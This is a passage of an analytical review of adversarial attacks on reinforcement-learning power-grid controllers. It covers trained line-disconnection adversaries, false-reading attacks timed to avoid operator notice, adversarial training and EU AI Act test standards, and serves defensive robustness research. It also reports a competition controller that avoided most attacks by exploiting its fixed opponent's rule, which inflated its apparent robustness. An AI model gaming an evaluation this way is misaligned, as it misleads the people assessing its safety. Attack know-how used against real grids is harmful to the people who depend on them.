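zenghsh3, the controller from the contest without an opponent, lost two thirds of its score, while rl_agnet lost a seventh. This fits the idea that practice against attacks makes controllers more robust, but as Omnes and colleagues acknowledge, one strong controller from the earlier contest is not enough to settle the question. Van der Sar and colleagues also describe the earlier contest as limited to topology actions, whereas entrants in the robustness track could redispatch generators too. If that is right, zenghsh3's larger loss may also be partly due to its inability to redispatch generators.

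Small differences in score are unreliable. Binbinchen scored 52.42 here but 46.89 in the comparison with its successor. That 5.53-point gap is more than twice the successor's gain of 2.23 points, whether it came from the scenarios or the random attacks.

### Prevention and correction

A controller can survive the loss of a line by reacting well afterwards, or by having kept the grid in a state where the loss does no harm. Omnes and colleagues wanted to measure the second ability, prevention. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines in turn and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. They combined the results in one number:

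N-1 score = Σ wⱼ Sⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1))

Sⱼ is 1 if losing line j causes no overload and 0 if it does, n is the number of attackable lines, and the sum starts with the most dangerous lines. λ controls how quickly the weights fall, and Omnes and colleagues set it so that the worst fifth of the lines carries 95% of the total weight. With ten lines, each weight is about 0.22 times the previous one, so a single dangerous line reduces the score to 22% of the maximum, and two reduce it to 5%. The score is therefore close to a yes-or-no test of whether the grid can lose any one of the ten lines without an overload.

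In 24 week-long scenarios without attacks, rl_agnet had the highest N-1 score almost all the time. For each of the ten lines, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under the reconnect-only baseline. But no controller could keep the grid secure for long when demand was high.

Binbinchen and lujixiang were hardly better than the baseline at prevention, although binbinchen's competition score was about five times the baseline's. Their strength presumably lies in correction, which Omnes and colleagues did not measure. Of the three controllers from the robustness track, only one clearly learned to prepare for attacks. The opponent may have encouraged this behaviour, but it didn't reliably produce it. To isolate the opponent's effect, someone would have to train the same controller with and without it.

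### Training the same controller with and without attacks

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues ran this experiment on a five-substation grid. They also varied how they represented the grid to the controller. Most controllers receive a flat list of numbers, but a graph-based controller also receives data on how the grid's elements are connected. One of their two graph designs has a node for each group of elements connected at a substation, and the other has a node for every line, generator, load and busbar.

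Training with an opponent reduced the number of training steps a controller needed before it could complete an attack-free scenario and never fail it again. When the graph had a node for every element, the average for most scenarios fell from around 1.5 million steps to about 0.1 million. With the other graph design, it fell from between 0.5 and 0.8 million to a similar level.

The averages without an opponent have huge spreads, such as 1.6 million plus or minus 2.47 million steps over five runs. Four runs that needed half a million steps and one that never succeeded, which counts as six million, would give almost exactly those figures. The opponent's main benefit may therefore have been preventing an occasional failed run, though five runs are few for judging how often runs fail.

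Van der Sar and colleagues got a very different result on a 14-substation grid. Training with an opponent reduced the share of attack-free episodes their controller completed from 78.6% to 35.4%. Under attack, it raised average survival from 4.7% to 5.7% of an episode, or about seven hours in 28 days. Even after they combined the settings that had worked best in separate tests, the controller survived only 8.6% of time steps under attack and never completed an episode. The equivalent controller in the attack-free version completed 94% of episodes.

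The severity of the opponent could explain why the two experiments gave conflicting results. When most attacks leave no good response, the controller trains on few examples of success and may learn behavior that hurts its performance in normal operation. Van der Sar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disabling certain lines left the network almost inoperable, and suggest repeating their tests with a more balanced opponent.

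### RL2Grid

Results are hard to compare because research teams choose their own grids, actions and rewards. *RL2Grid* standardizes them. It has 39 tasks on seven Grid2Op networks; 32 of the tasks involve topology control and seven involve adjusting generators. The topology tasks range in difficulty from 50 available actions to more than 73,000. The aim is to keep the grid running for a month.

Marchesini and colleagues also turned two habits of human operators into rules. The "idle" rule has the controller do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The "recovery" rule has it use quiet periods to return the grid to its original arrangement, one substation at a time. The table gives the share of the month that the learning algorithm PPO survived with 50 actions.

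| Grid | Opponent | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules help a great deal, but on the 36-substation grid the best version still fails after about eight days. The algorithms are basic and were trained for at most 48 hours, so a competition winner would probably do better. PPO with the recovery rule survives for less time on the 118-substation grid without an opponent than on the one with an opponent. The two grids differ in other ways, including the batteries, but the result still shows that a failure during an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it, and that testing the cause requires running the same scenario without the attack.

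*RL2Grid* also has versions of the topology tasks with explicit safety constraints. One constraint forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into islands, and the other caps the total amount of overloading in an episode. The constrained algorithm maximises

reward − Σ λᵢ (costᵢ − limitᵢ)

and raises the penalty weight λᵢ for as long as the controller exceeds limit i. It struggled even with 14 substations, and the constrained controllers overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task too hard to learn. Whatever the reason, adding a safety limit to the training objective did not produce a controller that respects it.

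### Attacks that no controller could survive

Some lines, called bridges, are the only connection to part of the grid. The 14- and 36-substation networks each have one bridge, and the 118-substation network has eight. If an opponent removes a bridge, it cuts off a customer or generator and the episode ends whatever the controller does, so the test measures only the layout of the grid.

Other lines become essential only under heavy demand, as AB does in the toy grid when the two towns together need more power than AC can carry. Whether an attack is survivable also depends on the actions available to the controller. If town B had a small power station, a controller could prepare for the loss of AB by starting the station in advance, and it should get credit for doing so.

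Such attacks have a large effect on long episodes. Suppose one attack a day hits one of ten lines with equal probability, and the grid can't run without one of the ten. Even a perfect controller would survive a week only 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and 28 days only 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). A completion rate of zero over a month could mean that the controllers are poor, or that almost no controller could have done better. Van der Sar and colleagues' results under attack don't show which explanation is right, though their attack-free results show that the controllers could run the grid in ordinary conditions.

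Researchers can separate the two causes to some extent. They can exclude bridges from the start. They can also check whether an area's demand exceeds what its own generators could produce plus the total capacity of the lines still connecting it. If it does, no rearrangement will help. In the remaining cases, an attack is survivable if any controller survives it, so running several controllers against the same attacks gives a minimum count of survivable attacks. A planning program given the attack in advance can add to that count, but its failure doesn't prove that an attack is unsurvivable, because it may have missed a solution.

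Excluding unsurvivable attacks can change a controller's survival rate considerably. If 60 of 100 attacks are unsurvivable and a controller survives 30 of the other 40, its rate rises from 30% to 75%. Omnes and colleagues' choice of maintenance lines roughly filters out unsurvivable attacks, since grid planners expect to manage without those lines for a while. An adversary trained only to cause blackouts has no such filter, and its reward would steer it towards the lines that no controller can do without.

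## Trained adversaries against the competition winners

In 2021 Pan and colleagues, including Yize Chen and Yuanyuan Shi from the Berkeley Lab work, trained programs to make three public entries from the 2020 L2RPN contests fail. KAIST won the spring contest, NANYANG came third in it, and PARL won a NeurIPS contest. A fourth target, D3QN, was a much weaker learned controller from Grid2Op's published baselines.

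### The adversary's objective

Write θ for the controller's parameters, θ′ for the adversary's, and J(θ, θ′) for the total reward the controller can expect when both are active. Ordinary training changes θ to raise J. Pan and colleagues froze θ and used PPO to solve the opposite problem:

minimise J(θ, θ′) by changing θ′ only

The adversary receives the full state of the grid and can disconnect a line. After the controller responds, the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's reward.

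The controller's reward at each step is a constant minus the operating cost while the grid is running, and zero after a blackout. An adversary therefore gains far more by causing a blackout than by raising costs. Suppose a normal step is worth 1 point and a scenario lasts three days, or 864 steps. An adversary that removes a tenth of the reward at every step leaves the controller with 778 points, while one that causes a blackout at step 7 leaves it with about 7.

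The adversary could attack at most once every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, which is about ten on the larger grid of 36 substations and 59 lines. Pan and colleagues also excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This rules out bridges, but it may leave in lines that every controller needs when demand is high.

Although the attack is described as white-box, the adversary needs only a copy of the controller that it can run. It removes power lines and observes the effect, without calculating anything from the controller's parameters.

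### How much random disconnection already does

The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout. For comparison, Pan and colleagues also tested two random attacks. One removed lines purely at random, and the other was more likely to remove lines carrying more power, an idea they credit to Omnes and colleagues.

| Attack | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
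|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Trained adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

On the larger grid, random disconnection alone reduces KAIST's performance by 683 steps, and the trained adversary reduces it by only another 20, so random disconnection accounts for 97% of the damage. For PARL the share is 89%, and on the small grid it is 72%. The paper's headline claim that its attacks reduce the winners' performance by over 90% is accurate, but random disconnection causes most of that drop.

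For the KAIST controller on the larger grid, it is unclear whether the trained adversary causes blackouts sooner than weighted random attacks do. The controller lasted an average of 35 steps against the trained adversary and 44 against weighted random attacks, with standard errors of 6 and 4 over three trials. When Pan and colleagues tested it again for their defence experiments, it lasted 46 and 44 steps respectively. Measured by reward, the trained adversary was more effective in both tests, though by a smaller margin in the second.

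PARL is the convincing case. It survived random attacks for more than eight hours, but the trained adversary blacked out its grid in about 35 minutes. That is only enough time for one attack, and Pan and colleagues report that one was enough in most runs. In an example on the small grid, the adversary removes one line and three others exceed their limits, whereas removing a random line typically overloads none.

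PARL's result under random attacks also looks surprisingly bad. PARL is presumably the controller that Omnes and colleagues list as rl_agnet, which lost only a seventh of its score against their opponent. That opponent attacked once a day, while Pan and colleagues allowed nearly six attacks a day. But PARL lasted only 104 steps, enough time for just two or three attacks, so it also failed after fewer attacks. The shorter recovery time between attacks or the choice of lines may explain this. Either way, the size of the drop in performance depends on the test conditions as well as the controller.

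### Transfer between controllers

In the transfer experiment, Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against one controller and used it on the others, all on the larger grid. The table again gives steps before a blackout.

| Adversary trained against | KAIST | NANYANG | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

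The adversary trained against KAIST cut NANYANG's survival from 451 steps to 98, while the adversary trained against NANYANG itself cut it to 186. Pan and colleagues describe the white-box attack as an upper bound on an adversary's strength, but here the transferred attack was stronger. A controller may therefore withstand the adversary trained against it only because that adversary was badly trained.

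The paper's explanation is that the adversary learns which lines are critical, and that these are much the same whichever controller runs the grid. This is plausible, but the transfer experiment has no random-disconnection control, so we can't tell how much of NANYANG's loss came from good targeting. KAIST's results are a reason for doubt, since it lasted 118 and 444 steps against the two transferred adversaries but only 55 under random disconnection in the earlier test. Both adversaries apparently did worse than choosing lines at random, even though the transfer table records the worst of three runs, which should make them look stronger. D3QN may be a poor opponent to train against because it fails after 128 steps even without an attack.

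Pan and colleagues also conclude that KAIST is more brittle than NANYANG, despite performing better without attacks. Part of their evidence comes from an adversary trained specifically against KAIST, which makes the comparison unfair to KAIST. The results are mixed under the neutral adversary, which was trained against D3QN. KAIST survives slightly longer than NANYANG but earns a lower reward.

### What hiding the controller would protect

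Pan and colleagues infer from the transfer results that hiding a controller's code or training method is not a sufficient defence. I think they are right about line-disconnection attacks, but their own random attacks are better evidence than the transfer table, because an attacker who can remove lines from KAIST's grid at random doesn't need to know anything about KAIST.

However, the experiment kept only the target controller secret. The adversary trained in the same simulator as its target, with the same grid model. It received the complete grid state at every step and practised on a contest winner that was stronger than NANYANG. A real operator might also hide its grid model. An attacker would then have to train on an approximate grid, with a substitute controller suited to that grid, and the paper does not show how well the attack would transfer.

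The grid model is probably a more valuable secret than the controller. An engineer who has the grid model can find critical lines without the controller by simulating the loss of each line in turn, as in an ordinary N-1 study.

Observation attacks can also transfer, though they depend more on the controller. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (2022) studies attacks on controllers that cut some demand after a fault so that voltages can recover. It reports that false readings computed to push a known controller towards cutting nothing also work against a controller with unknown parameters. The two controllers again shared a public simulator, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would work for someone who lacks the grid model.

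### Training the controller against the adversary

Pan and colleagues then used their adversary for defence. They trained KAIST for 100 rounds without attacks and another 100 with the adversary removing lines. They did this only with KAIST, partly because the training code for some of the other controllers was unavailable. Attacking a controller requires only a working copy, but retraining it as its designers did also requires the training code.

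The table shows how many steps KAIST survived after each kind of training.

| Trained against | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random attacks | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random attacks | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

After training against the adversary, KAIST survived 333 steps under the adversary's attacks, up from 46. Without attacks, its survival rose from 738 steps to the maximum of 864, so it no longer suffered any blackouts in the ten test scenarios. Longer training can't explain much of this improvement, because KAIST improved far less when it trained against random attacks. Training against random attacks may even have made it more vulnerable to the trained adversary, since its reward under that adversary's attacks fell from −76.5 to −85.7.

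The result also shows that many of the original failures were avoidable. In one comparison, both versions of KAIST lose the same line. The original version has an overloaded line one step later and is unstable after six steps, while the retrained version spreads the load and keeps operating. But 333 steps is only about 28 hours of a 72-hour scenario, so even the improved controller is far from reliable under attack.

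Van der Sar and colleagues found that training with an opponent badly damaged performance when there were no attacks, whereas Pan and colleagues found that it improved it. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues started from a competent controller. They say training was difficult when they started from random parameters instead, perhaps because a controller that can't yet run the grid learns little from being attacked.

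They did not retrain the adversary against the improved controller. The full problem is to choose θ so that J is as large as possible even after the adversary has picked its best reply:

maximise over θ [ the minimum over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

Pan and colleagues kept θ′ fixed and left the full problem to future work. The 333 steps therefore measure KAIST's resistance to the adversary it had trained against. The random attacks are a partial check, since this version of KAIST had not trained on them. It still lasted several times longer against them than before, so it had evidently learned something general about coping with lost lines. It is still unknown how it would perform against an adversary that searches for its remaining weaknesses.

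They did not alternate between the two because of evidence that the process converges slowly and adds no robustness. They cite *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which trained adversaries in simulated two-player robot games. In one game, the adversary won 87% of the time by behaving so strangely that its opponent fell over without being touched. After the opponent had practised against it, the adversary won only about 10% of the time. New adversaries trained against the improved opponent then won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying down and tripping it. These results give good reason to doubt a single round of defence but little reason to stop after one, and Gleave and colleagues considered a larger version of the same defence promising.

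### Overfitting to a released attack

A controller can learn to beat a particular attack without becoming more secure. In the toy grid, suppose town C has a 50 MW reserve station that needs half an hour to start. A released adversary always removes line AC at the evening peak, when B needs 30 MW and C needs 60. Without the reserve, AB would have to carry all 90 MW, and its limit is 45. A controller trained against this adversary can learn to survive every replay by running the reserve every evening, which leaves AB carrying only 40 MW after the attack.

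At noon, the towns together need 60 MW and the reserve is off. If AC fails then, AB carries 60 MW and disconnects long before the reserve can start. A controller that had learned the general rule of running the reserve whenever total demand exceeds 45 MW would survive at noon as well. Both controllers pass the released attack every time, so it can't distinguish them. An adaptive attack can, because a new adversary trained against the first controller would be rewarded for attacking at noon.

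The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a superhuman program whose developer had trained it on positions from a known attack. The original adversary never beat the defended program. After further training against that program, which took 8% of the computing power used to train the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack.

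Tseng and colleagues also ran the alternating process that Pan and colleagues had put off, with nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but this didn't reliably predict its results against a new one, which won 81% of games after being trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power. The defence did make the program harder to beat when it could search further ahead.

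A successful adaptive attack shows a real weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that the controller is secure, because the adversary may have trained badly, as the one built against NANYANG apparently did. A reasonable test would train several adversaries from different starting points, include some that had beaten other controllers, and compare them all with random disconnection.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

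Random opponents are still common in grid topology control. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tests its controllers against an "adversarial attacker" that disconnects lines at random, up to four times a day. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also disconnects lines at random, from a fixed list.

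A controller built for a 2026 competition avoided most attacks by exploiting a rule that its fixed opponent follows. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, noticed that the opponent cancels an attack in a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. Their controller, which uses optimisation and simulation rather than learning, therefore keeps one such line out of service in each of the three regions. Over 764 scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706.

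Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and warn that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. They suggest replacing the fixed opponent with attackers that adapt. The controller completed 89% of the scenarios without the trick, so it is clearly capable. But readers could not tell from a competition score alone that some of its apparent robustness came from preventing the attacks.

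Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, compared two methods of attacking a controller's observations on a 123-bus distribution grid. The simpler method takes one large step along the controller's gradient, and the stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes 20 small steps. A controller trained against the simpler method had no voltage violations under that method but 257 under the stronger one. A controller trained against the stronger method had none under either.

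These attacks are white-box, so each test computes new false readings for the controller under attack, which is much better than replaying old ones. But the stronger method was never tested against a controller trained on an even stronger one. The undefended controller also had 650 violations on true readings, so the stronger method's success may come partly from adversarial training fixing a poorly trained controller. The attack could shift each voltage reading by 0.1, the full width of the permitted range from 0.95 to 1.05. A controller that avoids violations under this attack may have learned to give little weight to its voltage readings.

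Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *ROAM*, compared fixed and adaptive attackers most directly. Their learned program defends a grid's measurements by continually reshuffling the sensors' identity labels, so that an intruder's false data ends up on the wrong sensors. They tested it first on recorded attacks it had not seen, then on an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that could observe the defender's latest settings. With the trained attacker, the share of attacks that escaped detection on the 118-bus grid fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.1%, but the error in the estimated grid state rose from 5.0% to 20.6%.

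Haider and colleagues report that the error grew by up to 2.6 times, but that figure is for a 14-bus grid. Their tables show a fourfold increase on 118 buses, although with a very wide spread. Judged by detection alone, the adaptive attacker would seem to have achieved nothing. The public release includes the trained defenders and the recorded attacks, but its description doesn't mention the trained attacker, so other teams may have to build their own to run the harder test.

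Studies of other kinds of control have found similar results. In computer-network defence, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) finds that learned attackers do more damage than fixed, scripted ones. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tests hardened controllers for simulated cars and drones. In one driving task, adversarial training cut the safety cost under random disturbances from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but under a new attack the cost was 65 to 72. In another task, controllers that simply drove more slowly had no safety cost under the same attack at the same strength, but they lost 7% to 15% of their normal reward, much as a grid operator gives up capacity to follow the N-1 rule.

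Topology controllers would be easier to test thoroughly than any of these systems, because the attacker has so few options. With ten lines and 864 steps, there are 8,640 ways to make a single attack in a scenario, and a simulator can try them all. With two attacks at least 50 steps apart, there are about 33 million combinations. A trained adversary becomes useful for a search that large, provided that someone retrains it against the controller under test.

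## Perturbation tests for the EU AI Act

European law will soon require the developers of some grid controllers to show that their products can withstand faults and attacks, but it doesn't specify a test for this. Tjhay and colleagues at INESC TEC, the Portuguese research institute that coordinates AI4REALNET, tried to supply one. They reused the Berkeley Lab gradient method and ran their tests in Grid2Op on a controller that someone else had trained.

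### What the Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, in itself or in its surroundings, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not specify how large a fault the system must tolerate or how far its performance may fall.

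The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for this group, partly because the technical standards for developers weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113* sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

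Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the Act covers only certain uses within each listed sector, so a controller is not high-risk just because it works on a grid. A program that automatically switches lines to prevent overloads looks like a safety component. A program that suggests switching plans to an operator is harder to classify, because the operator and the protection equipment can catch its mistakes before they affect the grid. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes, but a developer of a control-room recommender could still reasonably be unsure whether it is high-risk.

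The Omnibus also clarified a grace period for systems already on the market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The duties generally apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. A learned controller may need retraining when operators build new lines or connect new generators, which they do all the time. If retraining doesn't count as a significant design change, an older controller could stay outside the rules for years.

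### Three perturbation agents

Tjhay and colleagues use three programs they call perturbation agents to alter the controller's readings. None of the three changes the grid itself, so they carry out observation attacks or imitate natural faults.

The simplest agent introduces random measurement faults and corresponds to the part of Article 15 about unintended errors. It also serves as a control for the other two agents, as random noise did in the Berkeley Lab tests, but the comparison is fair only if the changes are of similar size. A dead sensor that shows zero has changed its reading by 100%, far more than a subtle attacker would risk.

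Another agent estimates a gradient from queries at every step and may change a reading by at most 10%. As in the Berkeley Lab tests, it needs only the controller's responses, but it tries to lower the value that the controller assigns to its best action. This objective suits topology control, where the actions are separate options instead of points on a scale. A small probe usually leaves the chosen option the same, so a gradient computed from the choice would be zero, but the values behind the choice change smoothly. Suppose a controller assigns 0.60 to "open BC" and 0.50 to "do nothing". If false readings reduce the first value to 0.48 and leave the second unchanged, the controller does nothing.

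This objective doesn't guarantee harm, since the controller's second-ranked action may be just as good as its top-ranked one. The method also needs many queries, about 6.5 million for a controller with 400 inputs over a 28-day episode of five-minute steps.

The last agent uses reinforcement learning to learn when to act. Timing matters because most steps are uneventful. In the toy grid with 60 MW of demand at C, all lines are within their limits, so a false reading that keeps the controller idle does no damage. The same false reading is dangerous half an hour later, when demand at C has risen to 90 MW and AB is overloaded. An agent that acts only at such moments can cause as much harm as one that acts constantly, and it gives the operator far fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

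### Measuring the damage

Tjhay and colleagues separate robustness, which is how little a disturbance changes the controller's behaviour and performance, from resilience, which is how well performance recovers afterwards. In a five-step episode that illustrates these measures, the controller earns a reward of 10 at every step when there is no disturbance.

| Step | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, disturbed | Action changed? |
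|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | No |

The reward lost is the sum of the differences between the two reward columns:

reward lost = 0 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 11

That is 22% of the undisturbed total of 50. Two of the five actions changed, or 40%. At step 4 the controller takes its usual action but still earns less than usual, because the grid has not yet recovered from the two earlier mistakes.

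The recovery measures describe this dip in reward. In this example, the reward takes two steps to fall from its normal level to its lowest point and two more to return. An operator would want to distinguish this controller from one that loses the same 11 points by earning slightly less at every step and never recovers.

Reward lost can be misleading on its own. Suppose another episode runs normally for four steps and then ends in a blackout, with a reward of zero at step 5. It loses only 10 points, so by this measure the blackout was less serious than the dip the controller recovered from. Counting the steps before failure corrects this, since the first episode never fails and the second fails at step 5.

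A count of changed actions can instead make harmless behaviour look bad, because several switching plans often relieve the same overload equally well. The similarity measure helps a little by comparing each changed action with the one it replaced, so moving one more element at the same substation counts as a smaller change than rearranging a different substation. But a small change can still be disastrous. When AB is overloaded in the toy grid, "open BC" and "do nothing" differ by a single switch, and one of them leads to a blackout.

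When counting changed actions, a tester can isolate the direct effect of false readings by giving the controller both the true and the altered readings at the same step and comparing the two actions it chooses. Comparing two full runs, with and without the disturbance, is less clean because the grids are in different states after the first changed action, and later actions may differ simply because the controller is responding correctly to a different situation. Reward lost and steps before failure measure the consequences that build up over time.

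The remaining measure identifies weak inputs, the readings that do the most damage when an agent alters them. It is probably the most useful measure for an engineer because it identifies what to fix. If most of the damage comes from altered loading readings on three lines, the operator can install second meters on those lines, or the developer can add a rule that compares each reading with the power flowing into and out of the line.

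### The case study

Tjhay and colleagues applied all this to the IEEE 14-bus grid, a small standard network, over 35 episodes. Their target was the curriculum agent, a public controller that follows binbinchen's approach from the 2020 robustness track. It is a much better target than the weak L2RPN controller in the Berkeley Lab tests.

The paper concludes that the framework is effective at identifying vulnerabilities. That conclusion is reasonable for a method that reports failures and weak inputs together, but it doesn't establish that the controller in the case study would satisfy Article 15. The paper leaves the choice of thresholds to future work, so the case study can describe how a controller responds but can't show whether it passes. The paper's text also disagrees in places with one of its results tables, so a team that wants a baseline for its own controller should rerun the tests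 instead of copying the published figures.

Even a perfect result over 35 episodes would be weak evidence of safety. A controller with an 8% chance of failing in each independent episode would get through all 35 about 5% of the time (0.92³⁵). A tester would need 299 episodes without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, and almost 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The simulator can produce that many on a 14-bus grid, although the gradient agent's queries would make it slow.

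The idle rule that most published controllers follow could also hide weaknesses in the neural network. While the rule keeps the controller idle, small changes to its input don't change its output, so the gradient agent finds no gradient to follow. A tester should therefore attack the rule separately, which doesn't require a gradient.

### What AI4REALNET has published since

The project has since extended the approach from power grids to railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three sectors. Each sector has its own perturbation agents, which simulate cyberattacks and failures. The project presents its recovery measures as a complement to the Act's idea of robustness. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation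 campaigns that are to produce all the results.

Outside researchers may have difficulty running the adversarial tests. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists the components of the project's open-source platform, and the perturbation agents are not among them. The list includes a function that predicts when a controller is about to fail, which could give an operator time to take over. AI4REALNET's *grid2op scenario* repository contains a 118-substation task in which the controller sees altered observations, with noise added by default. This is similar to the random agent but doesn't replace the other two agents.

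More may follow, since Bessa also writes that the project will release all its results as open source. The last release is planned for March 2027, when the project ends, nine months before the high-risk duties begin for electricity. If the agents come out by then, developers could use them while preparing their documentation. Until the agents are released, developers would have to rebuild them from the paper and make their own choices wherever it doesn't specify a detail, so two developers could get different results for the same controller.

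### How far the ISO standard covers reinforcement learning

A stricter test might come from ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), which sets out how to assess neural networks by formal methods. Assessors use these methods to try to prove mathematically that a network has some property, and the result can be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

The standard defines four kinds of property, none of which concerns reward. Stability means that the output stays the same when the inputs vary, and sensitivity is how much the output changes. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability is whether a system that acts in an environment over many steps can end up in a given set of states. These properties partly overlap with the perturbation tests. The share of actions changed is a sampled version of stability, the list of weak inputs resembles relevance, and the number of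 steps before failure is related to reachability.

ISO requires a stability criterion to hold throughout a defined domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". The toy grid shows why this is a much stronger requirement than passing tests on individual examples. Suppose a controller stays idle while the reading for every line is below 95% of its limit, and an attacker can change any reading by up to 10%. With 30 MW of demand at B and 90 MW at C, line AB is at 111% of its limit. The attacker can lower that reading only to 100%, so the controller still acts and a test of this case finds no weakness.

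If C needs only 80 MW, AB carries about 46.7 MW, or 104% of its limit. The false reading can now be as low as 93%, which keeps the controller idle until protection disconnects AB. All 110 MW then goes to AC, which can carry 100, and both towns lose power. The general condition is easy to find in this case. The attacker can hide an overload r when

0.9 × r < 0.95

which means any true loading from 100% to just under 105.6%. A test with a thousand episodes would miss the problem if none of the overloads fell within that narrow band, whereas a formal method would find it immediately. It would also confirm the repair. If the developer lowers the threshold to 90%, no overload can be hidden by a 10% change, though the controller will intervene more often on ordinary days.

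However, stability is an awkward requirement for topology control because the right action changes when a line goes from 99% to 101% of its limit. A controller that always gave the same answer to nearly identical readings would sometimes be wrong. ISO acknowledges part of this difficulty when it notes that a stability criterion depends on knowing the expected output in advance. For a grid with thousands of possible arrangements, the expected output is often unknown.

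Reachability fits reinforcement learning better, because it concerns the outcome and lets the controller choose how to achieve it. A grid operator could define failure as any state in which a customer has lost power, and require that the controller never reach such a state from a given set of starting conditions. ISO's example, aircraft collision avoidance, is a similar problem. If parts of the environment vary randomly, as demand and weather do, the criterion becomes a limit on the probability of failure.

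The obstacle is the amount of calculation required. If false readings can make a controller choose any of three actions at each step, an hour of 12 steps has 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences of actions, and a day has far too many to check one by one. Formal methods analyze groups of states instead of listing every sequence, but coarser groups make an inconclusive answer more likely. ISO warns that formal methods can have trouble with large problems.

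The standard also fits poorly with the controllers that do well in competitions. It describes techniques for several types of neural network, but not for the graph-based networks that some grid controllers use. It treats the neural network as the thing to verify, and a proof about the network alone wouldn't cover the idle rule in the toy example, where the failure occurred.

A newer part of the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods and is closer to what Tjhay and colleagues did. ISO (2025) has circulated a draft. Developers who follow it would specify the disturbances in advance, set thresholds, justify them in writing and measure how far performance drops. They would also test meaningful combinations of disturbances. For a grid, one obvious combination is a faulty meter during a storm that has taken a line out of service. Testing this would require running a perturbation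 agent and Grid2Op's line-disconnection opponent together.

The Act's harmonised standards, rather than either document, determine what European regulators will accept, because a developer who follows one can presume that the system complies with the duties it covers. The standard on robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still pending, but Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding *Robustness guideline* with an annex of metrics and test methods.

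### What a pass would certify

If a regulator or a standards committee filled in the missing thresholds, a pass might mean that, with readings altered by up to 10%, the controller lost no more than 10% of its reward and never caused a blackout in 300 episodes. That would rule out the kind of collapse that the Berkeley Lab team found, and it would let a buyer compare two controllers under the same conditions.

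The thresholds would have to include a minimum level of ordinary performance. Otherwise, a controller that never acts would get perfect marks on both measures while leaving every overload in place, because perturbed readings would neither change its action nor reduce its reward.

A pass would apply only to the controller version, grid and disturbances tested. It would not cover the physical loss of a line, because none of the three agents alters the grid itself. It also might not hold for a retrained controller or next year's network. To learn much about deliberate attacks, the tester would need to train a new agent against each controller, as with any adaptive attack.

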